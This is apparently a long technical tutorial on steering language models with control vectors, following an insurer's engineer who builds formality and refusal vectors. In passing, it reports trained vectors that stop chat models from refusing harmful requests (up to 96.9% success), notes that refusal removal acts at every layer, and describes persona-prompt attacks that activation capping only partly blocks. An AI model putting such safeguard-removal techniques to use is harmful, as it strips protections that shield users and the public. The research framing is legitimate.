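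At strength 1, v moves the average casual activation exactly onto the average formal one. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proves more generally that, among all fixed vectors, the mean difference gives the smallest average squared distance between the shifted negative activations and their positive partners. This makes difference-in-means a natural default, but it doesn't guarantee anything about what the model will write.

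It also covers only activations that start on the negative side. If a reply is already formal, with activation (3, 1, 1), adding v gives (5, 2, 1), which is further out than the average formal reply. Im and Li looked separately at multiple-choice questions on which a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model already preferred the desired answer. Steering with the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer by 7 to 53 percentage points across all seven behaviours they tested. Most of the insurer's assistant's replies will likewise already be formal before steering.

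### Checking the direction on pairs held back

The engineer checks whether v separates formal from casual replies by taking the dot product of each activation with v. In the example, the formal replies score 5 and 9, and the casual ones score 3 and 1. A new formal reply with activation (3, 0, 1) would score 6, and a new casual one with activation (1, 1, 1) would score 3, both within the range of the earlier scores for their group.

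Two numbers summarise such scores. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen formal reply scores higher than a randomly chosen casual one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The discriminability index d′ is the difference between the two average scores divided by the square root of the average variance. For the four building examples, the averages are 7 and 2 and the variances are 4 and 1, so d′ = 5/√2.5 ≈ 3.2.

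She needs the held-back pairs for this because activations have so many entries. With 4,096 entries, some flat boundary will separate almost any 1,000 activations perfectly, even if she labels them at random. *Understanding Unreliability* reports that classifiers trained on 500 positive and 500 negative activations separated them almost completely, even for behaviours that hardly responded to steering. This was to be expected, because the classifiers were scored on their training activations. Difference-in-means is less able to fit noise, but its scores on the pairs used to build the vector are still too optimistic, because each of those activations helped to set the direction.

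### What else gets into the vector

Averaging removes differences that vary randomly from pair to pair and keeps systematic ones. Suppose the third entry tracks reply length and the formal replies are always longer, which adds 3 to that entry. The vector becomes (2, 1, 3). Its squared norm is 14, of which 9 comes from length, so steering with it might mostly make the replies longer. More pairs of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the length component.

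Length is a likely confound here, because formal English tends to use more words. Held-out pairs won't expose the problem if they have the same bias, so the engineer should also test the vector on short formal replies and long casual ones. If the long casual replies score higher, she has built a vector for length. She can fix this by trimming the formal replies or by making the casual reply the longer one in half of the pairs.

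Mixing topic into the vector is a greater risk for the rule about legal advice. It would be better to pair each legal question with a reply that declines and a reply that gives the advice than to compare legal questions the model declined with claims questions it answered. The difference between those two sets contains the subject of law as well as the act of declining, so a vector built from it might make the model mention solicitors when asked about a stolen bicycle.

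In multiple-choice pairs, the answer letter can be a confound. If the formal option is always (B), the vector will also push toward "B", so the formal option needs to alternate between letters. This doesn't fully solve the problem. *Understanding Unreliability* (Tan et al., 2024) found that models' preferences for particular answer tokens explained part of the uneven results of steering even when the training data was balanced.

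### Principal components and probe weights

The engineer could instead process the same activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Some methods apply PCA to the differences within pairs, but this can fail badly. Suppose the differences are (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0). Their mean, (2, 0, 0), is the part they share. They vary only in the second entry, so PCA returns (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to the shared part. Im and Li saw something close to this in real activations for corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction), where positive and negative examples differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one PCA found.

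*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) randomly flips the signs of the differences before applying PCA, which fixes the method. If the second difference becomes (−2, 1, 0), the points vary most in the first entry and PCA returns (1, 0, 0). One of the two variants in the steering framework by Xu and colleagues has the same effect, because it subtracts each pair's midpoint from both activations. An engineer who reads that a paper "used PCA" needs to know which version it used. Any version that uses differences or midpoints requires genuine pairs, unlike difference-in-means. PCA also returns a direction without a natural length or sign, so the engineer has to set the sign by checking which group scores higher.

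The weights of a linear probe, a classifier trained to tell formal from casual activations, can also serve as the vector. But the classifier gives the most weight to the differences that separate the groups most reliably, even if they are small. Suppose that formal and casual replies differ on average by 2 in the first entry, with a variance of 4 within each group, and by only 0.1 in the second, with a variance of 0.0025. If the entries vary independently, linear discriminant analysis, a classical classifier, divides each difference by its variance. This gives weights of 0.5 and 40, so the vector points almost entirely along the second entry.

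That direction separates the replies well, but the second entry may be a faint by-product of formality that no later block uses. If so, adding the vector would do little to change the register. A vector can therefore pass the test on held-out pairs and still fail to steer the model, even if it was computed by difference-in-means. Before going further, the engineer should generate a few dozen replies with and without the vector and have the grader score them.

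### Sparse autoencoders and trained vectors

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a direction, stored as a column in the autoencoder's decoder matrix, that can serve as a control vector. In Xu and colleagues' method, the user describes a concept, searches automatically written feature labels, and picks a feature whose column to use.

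This method needs no pairs, but it needs an autoencoder for the insurer's exact model and layer, and a feature in it that matches formality. Neither is certain to exist. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points don't learn the same features. Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that an autoencoder trained on general web text missed the refusal direction of a chat model. The engineer can still use features to reduce a vector's side effects. *Understanding Unreliability* describes a method by Chalnev and colleagues, who fitted a linear model that predicts how a given vector will change all the features. They used it to construct vectors that raise one feature while disturbing the others as little as possible.

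All these methods compute a direction from recorded activations. Gradient descent can instead find v by adjusting its 4,096 numbers, with the model's weights frozen, until steered replies match the examples. This requires backward passes through the model, so it takes more memory and computing time than recording activations. The vector can also overfit the examples.

The methods differ in what they train on. A supervised vector needs only good replies. A preference-trained vector uses pairs, like the ones the insurer already has, and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. Cao and colleagues introduced this in 2024. Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, goes beyond a fixed vector. Its best-known form, LoReFT, computes

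h ← h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R is a matrix with a few rows, say four, and Rh gives the activation's position along those four directions. Wh + b is the target position learned in training, and the rest of the formula moves h there. With four rows, this takes 2 × 4 × 4,096 + 4 = 32,772 trained numbers. Because the change depends on h, LoReFT can treat casual and formal states differently, but it is no longer a control vector, and the serving software has to do more than add a fixed vector.

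At the other extreme, some researchers train a vector on a single example, much as Subramani and colleagues did for single sentences, and hope that it carries over to other inputs. In one test, they trained 24 such vectors to stop Gemma-2-2B-it, a small chat model, from refusing harmful requests. The vectors differed only in the training example and the type of objective, but the best worked on 96.9% of test requests and only three passed 70%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single vector tuned on a handful of validation prompts reached 93.1%. Starting each reply with the words "Here's a step-by-step" reached 30.0%, so the vector did more than force a compliant opening. An insurer with one perfect formal reply could try this method, but it would have to train several vectors and test them on other messages to choose one. It can easily write 200 pairs, so it has little reason to rely on a single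 example.

### How the methods compare

Im and Li compared difference-in-means, PCA without sign flips, and probe weights on seven behaviours, using the same layer throughout and choosing each method's multiplier on validation data. In the multiple-choice tests, difference-in-means had the highest accuracy on every behaviour, ranging from 62% to 90%, against 32% to 68% for PCA on the differences and 36% to 82% for the probe. They attributed part of the probe's lower accuracy to its vector being too short. When the model wrote free answers and GPT-4 graded them, difference-in-means did best on four behaviours and the probe on three. The probe did much better on corrigibility, where the gap between positive and negative steering was 7.58 points on a ten-point scale, against 2.28.

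Xu and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of the insurer's size:

| Method | Multiple choice (%) | Free answers (%) | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50.55 | 43.45 | 5.43 |
| Difference-in-means | 56.79 | 45.90 | 6.58 |
| PCA | 62.67 | 45.29 | 6.58 |
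| Probe weights | 56.67 | 44.31 | 5.52 |
| Supervised vector | 62.18 | 43.94 | 5.13 |
| LoReFT | 53.12 | 44.43 | 4.57 |

PCA did best on multiple choice, where it had done badly in Im and Li's tests. The version of PCA may explain some of this difference, and so may the fact that only one property was tested. On free answers, which are closer to what the insurer needs, all the methods scored within two points of one another, and the best, difference-in-means, beat no steering by only 2.45 points. On the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, LoReFT raised accuracy on free answers the most, from 27.17% to 33.41%, but its fluency score fell from 3.90 to 3.13.

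Both studies found that difference-in-means is rarely a bad choice, though their findings otherwise conflict and neither measured formality. The method also takes the least compute and is the easiest to inspect, so the insurer should probably start with it.

### From a written description to a vector

Writing 200 balanced pairs by hand is tedious. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced an automated pipeline that starts from a written description of a trait and ends with what they call a persona vector. It works in four steps:

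1. A language model turns the description into system prompts that encourage or discourage the trait, questions likely to bring it out, and a scoring rubric.
2. The target model answers each question under both kinds of system prompt.
3. A judge model scores the answers from 0 to 100, and the software discards those that fail.
4. The software records activations for the remaining answers, averages them over the reply tokens, and takes the difference in means.

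Wu and Henriksson used five versions of each instruction and 20 questions, which gives 100 combinations on each side. The instruction for impoliteness, for example, was to be blunt and not worry about courtesy. They kept only answers that the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored at least 50 on both the trait and coherence.

The pipeline makes it easy to build many vectors. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) built them for 53 traits with 40 questions each, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) started from 240 traits and generated 2,400 answers for each side of each trait. The choice of model for the first step seems to matter little. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that the vectors for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model still worked well when small open-weight models wrote the prompts.

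For the filter in the third step, *Neural Transparency* (2025) judged the two sides separately, keeping positive answers that scored above 50 and negative ones that scored below 50. If the insurer's model stayed casual about stolen bicycles even when told to be formal, this filter would remove the bicycle answers from the formal side but keep them on the casual side, and the vector would also encode the topic. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) avoids this by keeping or dropping both answers to a question together. A cutoff of 50 can also let through a pair that scored 51 and 49, which shows almost no contrast. *The Assistant Axis* looked for a gap of at least 50 points instead.

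None of these filters checks for length or warmth. A model told to be formal may also write more, apologise less and add disclaimers, and the judge will still pass any answer that is formal and coherent. This may partly explain why steering Qwen3-4B toward "serious", the opposite of humorous, noticeably lowered answer quality in Wu and Henriksson's study.

The system prompt can also affect the vector. The reply tokens attend to it, so if the instruction to be formal is still in the context during the fourth step, the activations also reflect the instruction itself. The engineer can prevent this by restoring the company's ordinary system prompt before she records the activations. The replies won't change, because their text is already fixed by then.

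For the insurer, combining the two approaches looks best. The pipeline can draft formal and casual replies to 200 real customer messages (with names and policy numbers removed), and the engineer can edit them until the two sides match in length, sympathy and content. She runs the edited pairs through the model in the production template, averages the activations over the reply tokens, and subtracts one side's average from the other's. The 150 building pairs take 300 forward passes. Each pass produces activations at every layer, so she gets 32 candidate vectors, one per layer.

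## Setting the layer, token positions, strength and trigger

The insurer's engineer now has 32 candidate vectors for formality, one per layer. She has to choose the layer at which to add a vector, the token positions, the strength and the requests that trigger it. She chooses the layer first because activations differ in size between layers, so the same strength steers the model strongly at one layer and weakly at another.

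### Finding the layer

Middle layers often work best, perhaps because in the first few layers the residual stream still mostly describes individual tokens, and near the end few blocks remain to process the vector. The middle is therefore a good place to start the search.

She could try the vectors from layers 8, 11, 14, 17, 20 and 23 at five strengths each, on 50 customer messages. That makes 1,500 steered replies, plus 50 unsteered ones for comparison. The grader scores each reply for formality and, separately, for whether it makes sense and answers the question. She then tests the layers on either side of the best-scoring one.

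*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* notes that activations tend to grow with depth. If an engineer tested the same five raw strengths at every layer, each would be a stronger push relative to the activations at layer 8 than at layer 23, so she should express strength as a fraction of the average activation norm at that layer. She also needs to score the best setting again on new messages, because the highest score among 30 settings will be partly due to luck.

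The sweep may not find a layer that works. *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) reports that some concepts can't be steered, and that a vector that helps on average can still backfire on a non-trivial fraction of inputs. If no layer gives noticeably more formal replies that still make sense, she should go back to her pairs or try a different method.

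She could also add vectors at several layers at once, but the additions accumulate in the residual stream. If she adds a tenth of the activation norm at each of eight layers, in similar directions, they total most of that norm unless later blocks cancel some of it. Starting with one layer is simpler.

### Prompt tokens, generated tokens or both

If the engineer adds the vector only to the customer's message, the reply changes because the reply's tokens attend to the altered activations. The model may then treat "my bike got nicked last nite" as a more formal complaint and answer more formally. But the vector may also obscure details that the reply needs, and its effect probably fades as the model's own words make up more of the context.

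Adding the vector to the generated tokens leaves the message unchanged and acts directly on each word the model writes. But the activation at the last prompt token produces the first token of the reply. If steering starts at the first generated token, the unsteered model has already chosen "Hey", and the rest of the reply may follow from that. The engineer should therefore also steer the last prompt token, which normally belongs to the chat template.

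*The Assistant Axis* steered every token. This is the easiest approach to implement, but it disturbs the model most and complicates the caching of shared prompts in a serving engine. For the formal register, steering from the last prompt token onward looks best. For refusals, the first sentence usually determines whether the model refuses, so the software could stop steering after that. If it continued, the assistant might repeat its refusal within the same reply.

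Reply length matters too, since Li and colleagues report that steering becomes less reliable in long outputs. This may be because each steered token becomes context for the next, so the vector's effects accumulate. A setting she tuned on 20-token replies may fail on a four-paragraph explanation of an excess.

### How hard to push

How much a given strength α changes an activation depends on the norms of the steering vector and the activation. For example, the vector v = (2, 1, 0) from the two pairs of replies has a norm of 2.24, and the activation h = (1, 2, 2) has a norm of 3. Adding v to h at strength 1 gives (3, 3, 2), a change of about 0.75 times h's norm. The raw α in a paper is therefore of little use by itself. A strength of 12 in one study and 0.75 in another could produce similar relative changes if the vectors and activations differ in size.

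As α rises from zero, the replies usually don't change at first, then show the intended change, then become repetitive or incoherent. In an example from *The Assistant Axis*, researchers told Qwen 3 32B to act as an economist and asked where it came from. Without steering, it said Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from its usual assistant character, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, it wrote that it was "here to make sense of this world" and talked about becoming free.

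The rescaling before each block helps explain the breakdown. At strength 10, the example becomes (21, 12, 2). Scaled back to h's original norm of 3, that is about (2.60, 1.48, 0.25). The blocks now receive 0.25 in the third entry instead of 2, even though the vector doesn't touch that entry. If it carried information about the stolen bicycle, most of that information is lost. Every token now gives the blocks nearly the same input. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* observed the end point of this process by multiplying a single entry of an attention head's activation by increasing factors, up to 100,000. The model's output converged on a fixed distribution of tokens that depended on the entry chosen.

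The insurer should choose the smallest strength that meets its target for formality, because the highest-scoring strength may be close to the point where replies become incoherent.

### Adding, removing and capping

A fixed addition moves every activation by the same amount, even when the reply is already formal. Im and Li's results suggest that this can make such replies worse. Two other operations depend on how far the activation already lies along the vector. That distance is the projection of h on v, which is the dot product of h and v divided by the norm of v. Here it is 4 / 2.24 = 1.79.

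Projection removal subtracts this component. With v̂ for the vector scaled to length 1,

h ← h − (h · v̂) v̂

which gives (−0.6, 1.2, 2), with a projection of zero. Activation capping leaves h alone unless its projection crosses a limit τ, and then moves it just back to the limit. With a ceiling of 1.0, h becomes about (0.29, 1.65, 2). A floor works the other way and raises projections that are too low:

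h ← h − v̂ · min(h · v̂ − τ, 0)

| Operation | Result for h = (1, 2, 2) | Projection on v |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2, 2) | 1.79 |
| Addition at strength 1 | (3, 3, 2) | 4.02 |
| Projection removal | (−0.6, 1.2, 2) | 0 |
| Ceiling at 1.0 | (0.29, 1.65, 2) | 1.0 |
| Floor at 2.5 | (1.64, 2.32, 2) | 2.5 |

Removal would set the projection of h to zero, which is lower than that of a typical casual reply. In the two pairs that gave v, the average projection was 3.13 for formal replies and 0.89 for casual ones. Removal suits behaviours that an engineer wants to eliminate, and it usually has to run at many layers because later blocks can write the direction back into the stream. *ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026), which presents a system for running such interventions in a serving engine, lists the best-known method for removing a model's refusals as acting at every layer.

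To keep replies formal, the insurer wants a floor. A floor of 2.5 would make a reply that was turning chatty more formal and leave the average formal reply unchanged.

*The Assistant Axis* is the main test of this idea. Its vector runs from a model's average activation while playing other characters, such as ghosts and bards, to its average when answering as its usual self. A low projection onto this vector means the model has drifted out of its assistant role. To set the floor, the researchers computed projections for 912,000 responses, some in character and some not, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles over various ranges of layers. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between safety and capability, at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Capping had to run at several layers at once to be useful, perhaps because later blocks lower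 the projection again. Each layer adds only enough to reach the floor, so the corrections don't accumulate as repeated additions do.

They then gave the models 1,100 prompts that assigned them a harmful persona to draw out harmful answers. Without intervention, these prompts succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme hosted part of the work, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary.

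These are good results for such a simple operation, but a 60% cut from those starting rates still leaves a quarter to a third of the attacks working. The benefit on new prompts could also be smaller, because the researchers chose the layers and the floor using these same evaluations. The floor changes more ordinary responses than "25th percentile" suggests. That percentile was about where the ordinary assistant's average response lay, so if ordinary responses spread evenly around that average, the floor slightly changes about half of them.

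A floor also depends on the kind of text used to calibrate it. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Two separate English versions had a cosine similarity of 0.969, while the other languages' similarity to English ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. English was the only language in which the model's normal state lay above the English floor. In the other 30, capping would have altered the assistant's ordinary behaviour, most of all in languages with little training text.

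They tested the consequences with plain addition, scaled to the average activation norm in each language. On harmful requests in nine languages, each preceded by a persona prompt, the model gave clear and useful help 51.1% of the time unsteered and 22.9% at strength 0.75. Pushing away from the assistant with a language's own axis raised the rate by only 2.1 percentage points more than pushing with the English one. For addition, then, the English vector seems to work tolerably well in other languages, but the floor doesn't carry over. If the insurer serves customers in Polish, it should recalibrate τ on Polish replies even if it keeps the English vector.

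### Strengths that depend on the input

A floor already adds a different amount to each activation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, reach nearly the same operation from a classifier. They train a linear probe that gives the probability of a property as sigmoid(w · h + b), where w holds the weights and b is a constant. They use w, scaled to length 1, as the control vector, and compute the smallest strength that raises the probability to a chosen level p:

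α = (s − b − w · h) / ‖w‖

Here s is the probe score that corresponds to p, and α is zero if the probability is already high enough. Suppose w = (2, 1, 0), b = −6 and p = 0.5, so s = 0. For h = (1, 2, 2), the score is 4 − 6 = −2, which gives a probability of 0.12, and α is 2 / 2.24 = 0.89. Steering moves h to (1.8, 2.4, 2), which has a score of zero. For a formal reply at (3, 1, 1), the probability is already 0.73, so α is zero. In both cases the rule sets a floor of 2.68 on the projection, so the main difference from capping is that the limit is set by a probability instead of a percentile.

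On 1,000 highly toxic prompts, the better version of this method cut Llama-2-7b-chat's average toxicity score from 0.181 to 0.088, while Turner and colleagues' fixed-scale vector cut it only to 0.162. On the base model, the better version barely helped, lowering the score from 0.415 to 0.396. Both models date from 2023. The two methods also built their vectors differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from adapting the strength.

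*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* changes only selected entries of an activation. For each entry, it counts how often the value is higher in the good example of a contrastive pair than in the bad one. It selects at most 100 of the most consistent entries and multiplies each by a factor that grows with its consistency. If an entry is higher in the good example in 90% of pairs and the overall strength is 0.5, the entry grows by 45%, for example from 2 to 2.9.

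The paper motivates this with a test of one attention head in Llama 2-7B-Chat on a set of yes-or-no questions. The model scored 70.52% unsteered, 73.70% when an earlier method steered whole blocks, and 74.53% when only entry 84 of that head was steered. But entry 84 was the best of the 32 entries tried in that head, which biases its score upward. Multiplication also turns an entry of −2 into −2.9, which moves it away from the good examples if they tend to have higher values. Trying this method on a formality vector spread over 4,096 entries would be an interesting experiment, but the insurer shouldn't start there.

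Li and colleagues argue that the direction itself should vary with the context. If they are right, adapting α alone can't correct the steering for an input where v points the wrong way.

### Deciding when to steer

The rule about legal advice needs a trigger. Conditional steering provides one inside the model. The design comes from a 2025 paper by Lee et al. on conditional refusal (a different Lee from the one behind the survey on linearity). Blum and colleagues implement it like this:

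1. Beforehand, the engineer builds a condition vector, which detects the kind of request, and a separate refusal vector.
2. When a message arrives, the model runs as far as layer 12, and the software computes the cosine similarity between the activation there and the condition vector.
3. It compares the similarity with a threshold θ.
4. If the similarity is above θ, it adds the refusal vector at layers 15 to 23. Otherwise it adds nothing.

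Suppose the condition vector is (0, 1, 1) and θ is 0.6. A message with activation (1, 2, 2) has a similarity of 0.94, so the software steers toward a refusal. A message with activation (2, 1, 0) has a similarity of 0.32, so the software doesn't steer. The test happens at an earlier layer than the addition, so both fit into a single forward pass.

The two vectors need different training pairs. The condition vector is meant to capture the topic, so the engineer can build it by comparing legal questions with claims questions, a comparison that would have spoiled the refusal vector. She should add hard cases to both sets. "My solicitor needs my claim number" uses legal vocabulary but should be answered, while "What can I do if my landlord just ignores me?" asks for legal advice without using any legal terms.

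*ORIGAMI* runs the test separately for every token. The insurer would do better to run it once per message, at the last prompt token, and apply the result to the whole reply. Otherwise the steering could switch off halfway through a sentence. Testing at the end of the prompt should also help with follow-ups such as "and how long do I have?", which count as legal questions only because of earlier messages.

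Raising the threshold θ reduces false positives but increases misses. When the target requests are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make the trigger fire wrongly more often than correctly. Suppose the assistant gets 10,000 messages a day, of which 200 ask for legal advice. A trigger that catches 90% of those and wrongly fires on 3% of the rest would fire correctly 180 times and wrongly 294 times, so most of the people it pushed toward a refusal would have an ordinary question about a claim. With a higher θ, it might catch only 75% but fire on 0.5% of the rest, which gives 150 correct firings and 49 wrong ones.

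The second setting looks much better for the insurer, because when the trigger misses a request, the unsteered model handles it and usually declines anyway. However, the trigger may tend to miss the same questions that the model wrongly answers, so the engineer should test the trigger on those questions as well as on legal questions in general.

Companies already run related detectors on live traffic, mainly to monitor it. Blum and colleagues cite Google's misuse probes for Gemini, which needed different versions when the kind of input shifted. They also cite Anthropic's tests of cascades, in which a probe that uses little compute examines every request and probes that use more examine only the suspicious ones. The insurer could copy the cascade by setting a low threshold at layer 12 and having a second classifier confirm each detection before steering starts.

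### Using several vectors at once

When the trigger fires, the insurer will be running two vectors at once, one for formality and one for refusal. The simplest way to combine vectors is to add them, but they interfere if they overlap. Suppose the company also wanted more warmth and had a vector (−1, 0, 2) for it. Its cosine similarity with the formality vector (2, 1, 0) is −0.4, so with both vectors scaled to length 1, each unit of warmth removes 0.4 units of formality, and vice versa. Raising both projections by 1 then requires a strength of 1.67 for each vector, compared with 1 if they didn't overlap.

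She could instead remove the overlap by subtracting from the warmth vector its component along formality. That leaves (−0.2, 0.4, 2), which is perpendicular to (2, 1, 0). Adding it no longer changes the formality projection at that layer, but later blocks may still combine the two. Zhang and colleagues handle overlaps by solving for all the strengths together to find the smallest total strength that brings every probe to its target.

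*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) replaces the separate vectors with one non-linear classifier trained for all the properties. During inference, it steers along the classifier's gradient at the current activation. This can account for interactions that no sum of fixed vectors captures, but the serving software has to compute gradients.

The insurer can avoid much of the problem by switching off the formality vector whenever the trigger fires, if its refusals are formal enough without it.

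### Hewitt's counterexamples

All of this assumes that more of v means more formality and that adding two vectors produces both effects. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to both assumptions. Hewitt takes the assumptions from a 2024 statement by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. The first, "intensity as scaling", holds that a longer vector means a stronger presence of the same feature. The second, "composition as addition", holds that the sum of two feature vectors represents both features.

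In his first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector that steers a language model toward four tasks, but only one at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. In his second experiment, he trained two vectors that each steer toward their own task but, when added together, steer toward a third, unrelated one. He concludes that people who work on interpretability and safety should stop relying on the linear hypothesis, expect the network to process any intervention in complicated ways, and focus on evaluation.

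This means the engineer can't assume that α = 0.4 gives good replies just because 0.2 and 0.6 do. A grader that scores only formality wouldn't detect a new behaviour that appears between those two strengths. This problem is more likely with methods that compute the strength for each input, because they use a range of strengths in production. With these methods, she would have to test inputs that need almost no correction as well as those that need the most.

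Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can answer that Hewitt searched for strange vectors, with thousands of numbers to adjust, and that finding some is little evidence about an ordinary difference in means. Hewitt anticipates this objection. He sees no reason to call averages of activations more natural, points out that trained vectors often steer better, and asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define it. He grants that such a definition may exist and that his results don't rule out some directions being truly linear, so the weak form of the hypothesis could still be true.

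Some results also fit the linear picture. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works better when the differences within the training pairs point in similar directions, as expected if the property has a direction. In *Experiments in Evaluating Steering Vectors*, the average of three vectors for the same behaviour beat each of them alone, so adding vectors sometimes works. But when Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tried to break down control vectors for 950 concepts in a small Gemma model into sparse-autoencoder features, the features for the same concepts were among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. The autoencoders could be at fault, however.

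The defenders' first answer seems right about the insurer's own vector. Nobody trained that vector to do four things, so it is unlikely to have a hidden second behaviour at some intermediate strength. But adding the formality and refusal vectors together creates a new intervention, and good results for each vector alone don't show that the combination is safe. If the insurer keeps both vectors on when the trigger fires, the engineer has to test them together at the strengths she plans to use.

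## Which output changes have been demonstrated

Researchers have used control vectors to change the format, length, tone, personality and truthfulness of a model's answers, and how much the model reasons before answering. The best evidence comes from text that the models wrote freely. For some properties, mainly truthfulness, much of the evidence comes only from tests in which the model chooses between given answers. These tests are a weaker guide to what the insurer's customers would read.

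### Format, length and particular words

Format is easy to measure, because a script can check whether a reply is valid JSON or contains a comma. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, tested four chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters: Phi-3 Mini, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Mistral 7B. Their contrastive pairs consisted of the same request with and without a written instruction, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a demand for JSON. They averaged the differences at the last prompt token and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a direction u. They then set the strength separately for each activation h:

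α = z̄ − h · u

Here z̄ is the average projection for prompts that contain the instruction. If z̄ is 5 and the current projection is 1.5, the software adds 3.5u. If the projection is 6, it subtracts u. This rule moves every projection to z̄, unlike the floor suggested for the insurer, which only raises low projections.

One study tested four models on 163 format prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a script can verify. With the instruction removed from the prompt, the unsteered models complied about 10% of the time by accident, for example when a reply happened to need no commas. Steering raised this to about 30%. With the instruction included, the unsteered models complied 60% to 90% of the time, and steering clearly helped two of the four.

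Multiplying a vector by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens' scores it raises most. The JSON vector favoured brackets and "json", the German one favoured common German words such as "die" and "im", and the Urdu one favoured "Islam" and "Pakistan". Stolfo and colleagues count these results as a sign that the vectors captured the right thing, but the Urdu tokens look more like a topic mixed in with the language. The insurer's engineer can run the same check on her formality vector in seconds. Words like "regret" near the top would be reassuring, while "premium" would suggest that the vector had also picked up the topic of insurance.

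To measure how steering affected answer quality, Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o write five yes-or-no questions about what a good answer to each request should contain, then use them to score the replies. In most cases steering lowered the scores slightly, by about as much as adding the written instruction did. In a few cases the steered model repeated itself or wrote nonsense. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) calls this kind of damage oversteering and attributes it to methods that keep the same settings throughout a reply. Its own method adjusts the steering strength at every generated token.

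Length responds more smoothly to steering. Stolfo and colleagues built a vector from general requests to be brief and applied it to Phi-3 at several strengths. Asked for a film plot, the model wrote 324 words unsteered, 228 at strength 5, 203 at strength 10, 81 at strength 20 and 23 at strength 40. On 200 other prompts that each included a limit of one to five sentences, strength 20 improved compliance at every limit, though the vector can't by itself guarantee a reply of exactly three sentences.

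Keeping a model from using particular words is less straightforward. Suppose the insurer wants to keep "guaranteed" out of its replies. Stolfo and colleagues first built vectors from instructions not to use a word, but these made the word more likely. They then built vectors from requests to include the word, using 20 examples for each, and subtracted them. This worked whether or not the prompt also banned the word. In one case where the prompt banned "step", the unsteered model still wrote "By following these steps", while the steered model wrote "By following this comprehensive guide". The insurer could make the same mistake with its other rule, because a vector built from the instruction "do not give legal advice" might push the model toward talking about law.

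Stolfo and colleagues also steered Phi-3 with two vectors at once, one for format and one for length. They added each vector at the layer where it had worked best alone, and compliance with both requirements improved.

### Tone and the formal register

Tone was one of the first properties researchers changed, as in the "Love" and "Hate" example from Turner and colleagues. The early version of their paper, *Activation Addition*, claimed control over such properties without harming the model's performance. Later tests in free text have been less encouraging. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a forum post, tested Auto Steer, a commercial tool that automatically selects the features it steers with. Across ten steering goals and 30 prompts on two sizes of Llama, steering alone lowered the coherence score by about 0.6 points and still fell short of the target behaviour. This result is weak evidence about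 steering with a difference in means built from clean pairs, but it is a reason to grade coherence alongside tone.

The insurer cares about formality in particular, but there is less evidence for it than for sentiment. One of the few direct tests is *Same recipe, different curves*, a post on bamdad's personal blog, for which he built vectors for sentiment, verbosity and formality in a Qwen, a Llama and a Mistral model. When he rebuilt Mistral's sentiment vector from 70% of the data, it kept nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.95. Only Mistral's formality vectors failed the test, with similarities of −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69. A method like PCA, which gives vectors an arbitrary sign, could produce the sign flips but not the variation in size.

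A single blog post is weak evidence, but the engineer has already recorded the activations, so she can repeat the check with almost no extra work. She can draw 70% of her pairs at random several times, compute a vector from each draw and compare the vectors. If they aren't similar, more tuning won't help.

### The 512-concept study

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (*Science*, February 2026) is the largest test of what can be steered. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues described the method in an earlier version, *Aggregate and conquer* (2025). They train a non-linear classifier to recognise a concept from activations, then find the direction in which a small change to an activation most affects the classifier's output. To do this, they take the gradient g of that output with respect to the activation for each example, and average the matrices ggᵀ. The top eigenvector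 of the average is the control vector.

Suppose three examples have gradients (2, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). The average matrix has 5/3 and 1/3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the control vector is (1, 0). The first two gradients point in opposite directions, but squaring prevents them from cancelling. A concept can therefore have a strong direction even if the classifier's output rises along it in some examples and falls in others.

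Beaglehole and colleagues added such vectors at every layer and could combine them, for example to get dishonest answers in Shakespearean English. Their main test used 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, experts in academic fields, and people who love a particular place. The *Science* version also reports that the vectors carry over between human languages. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, newer and larger models were more steerable.

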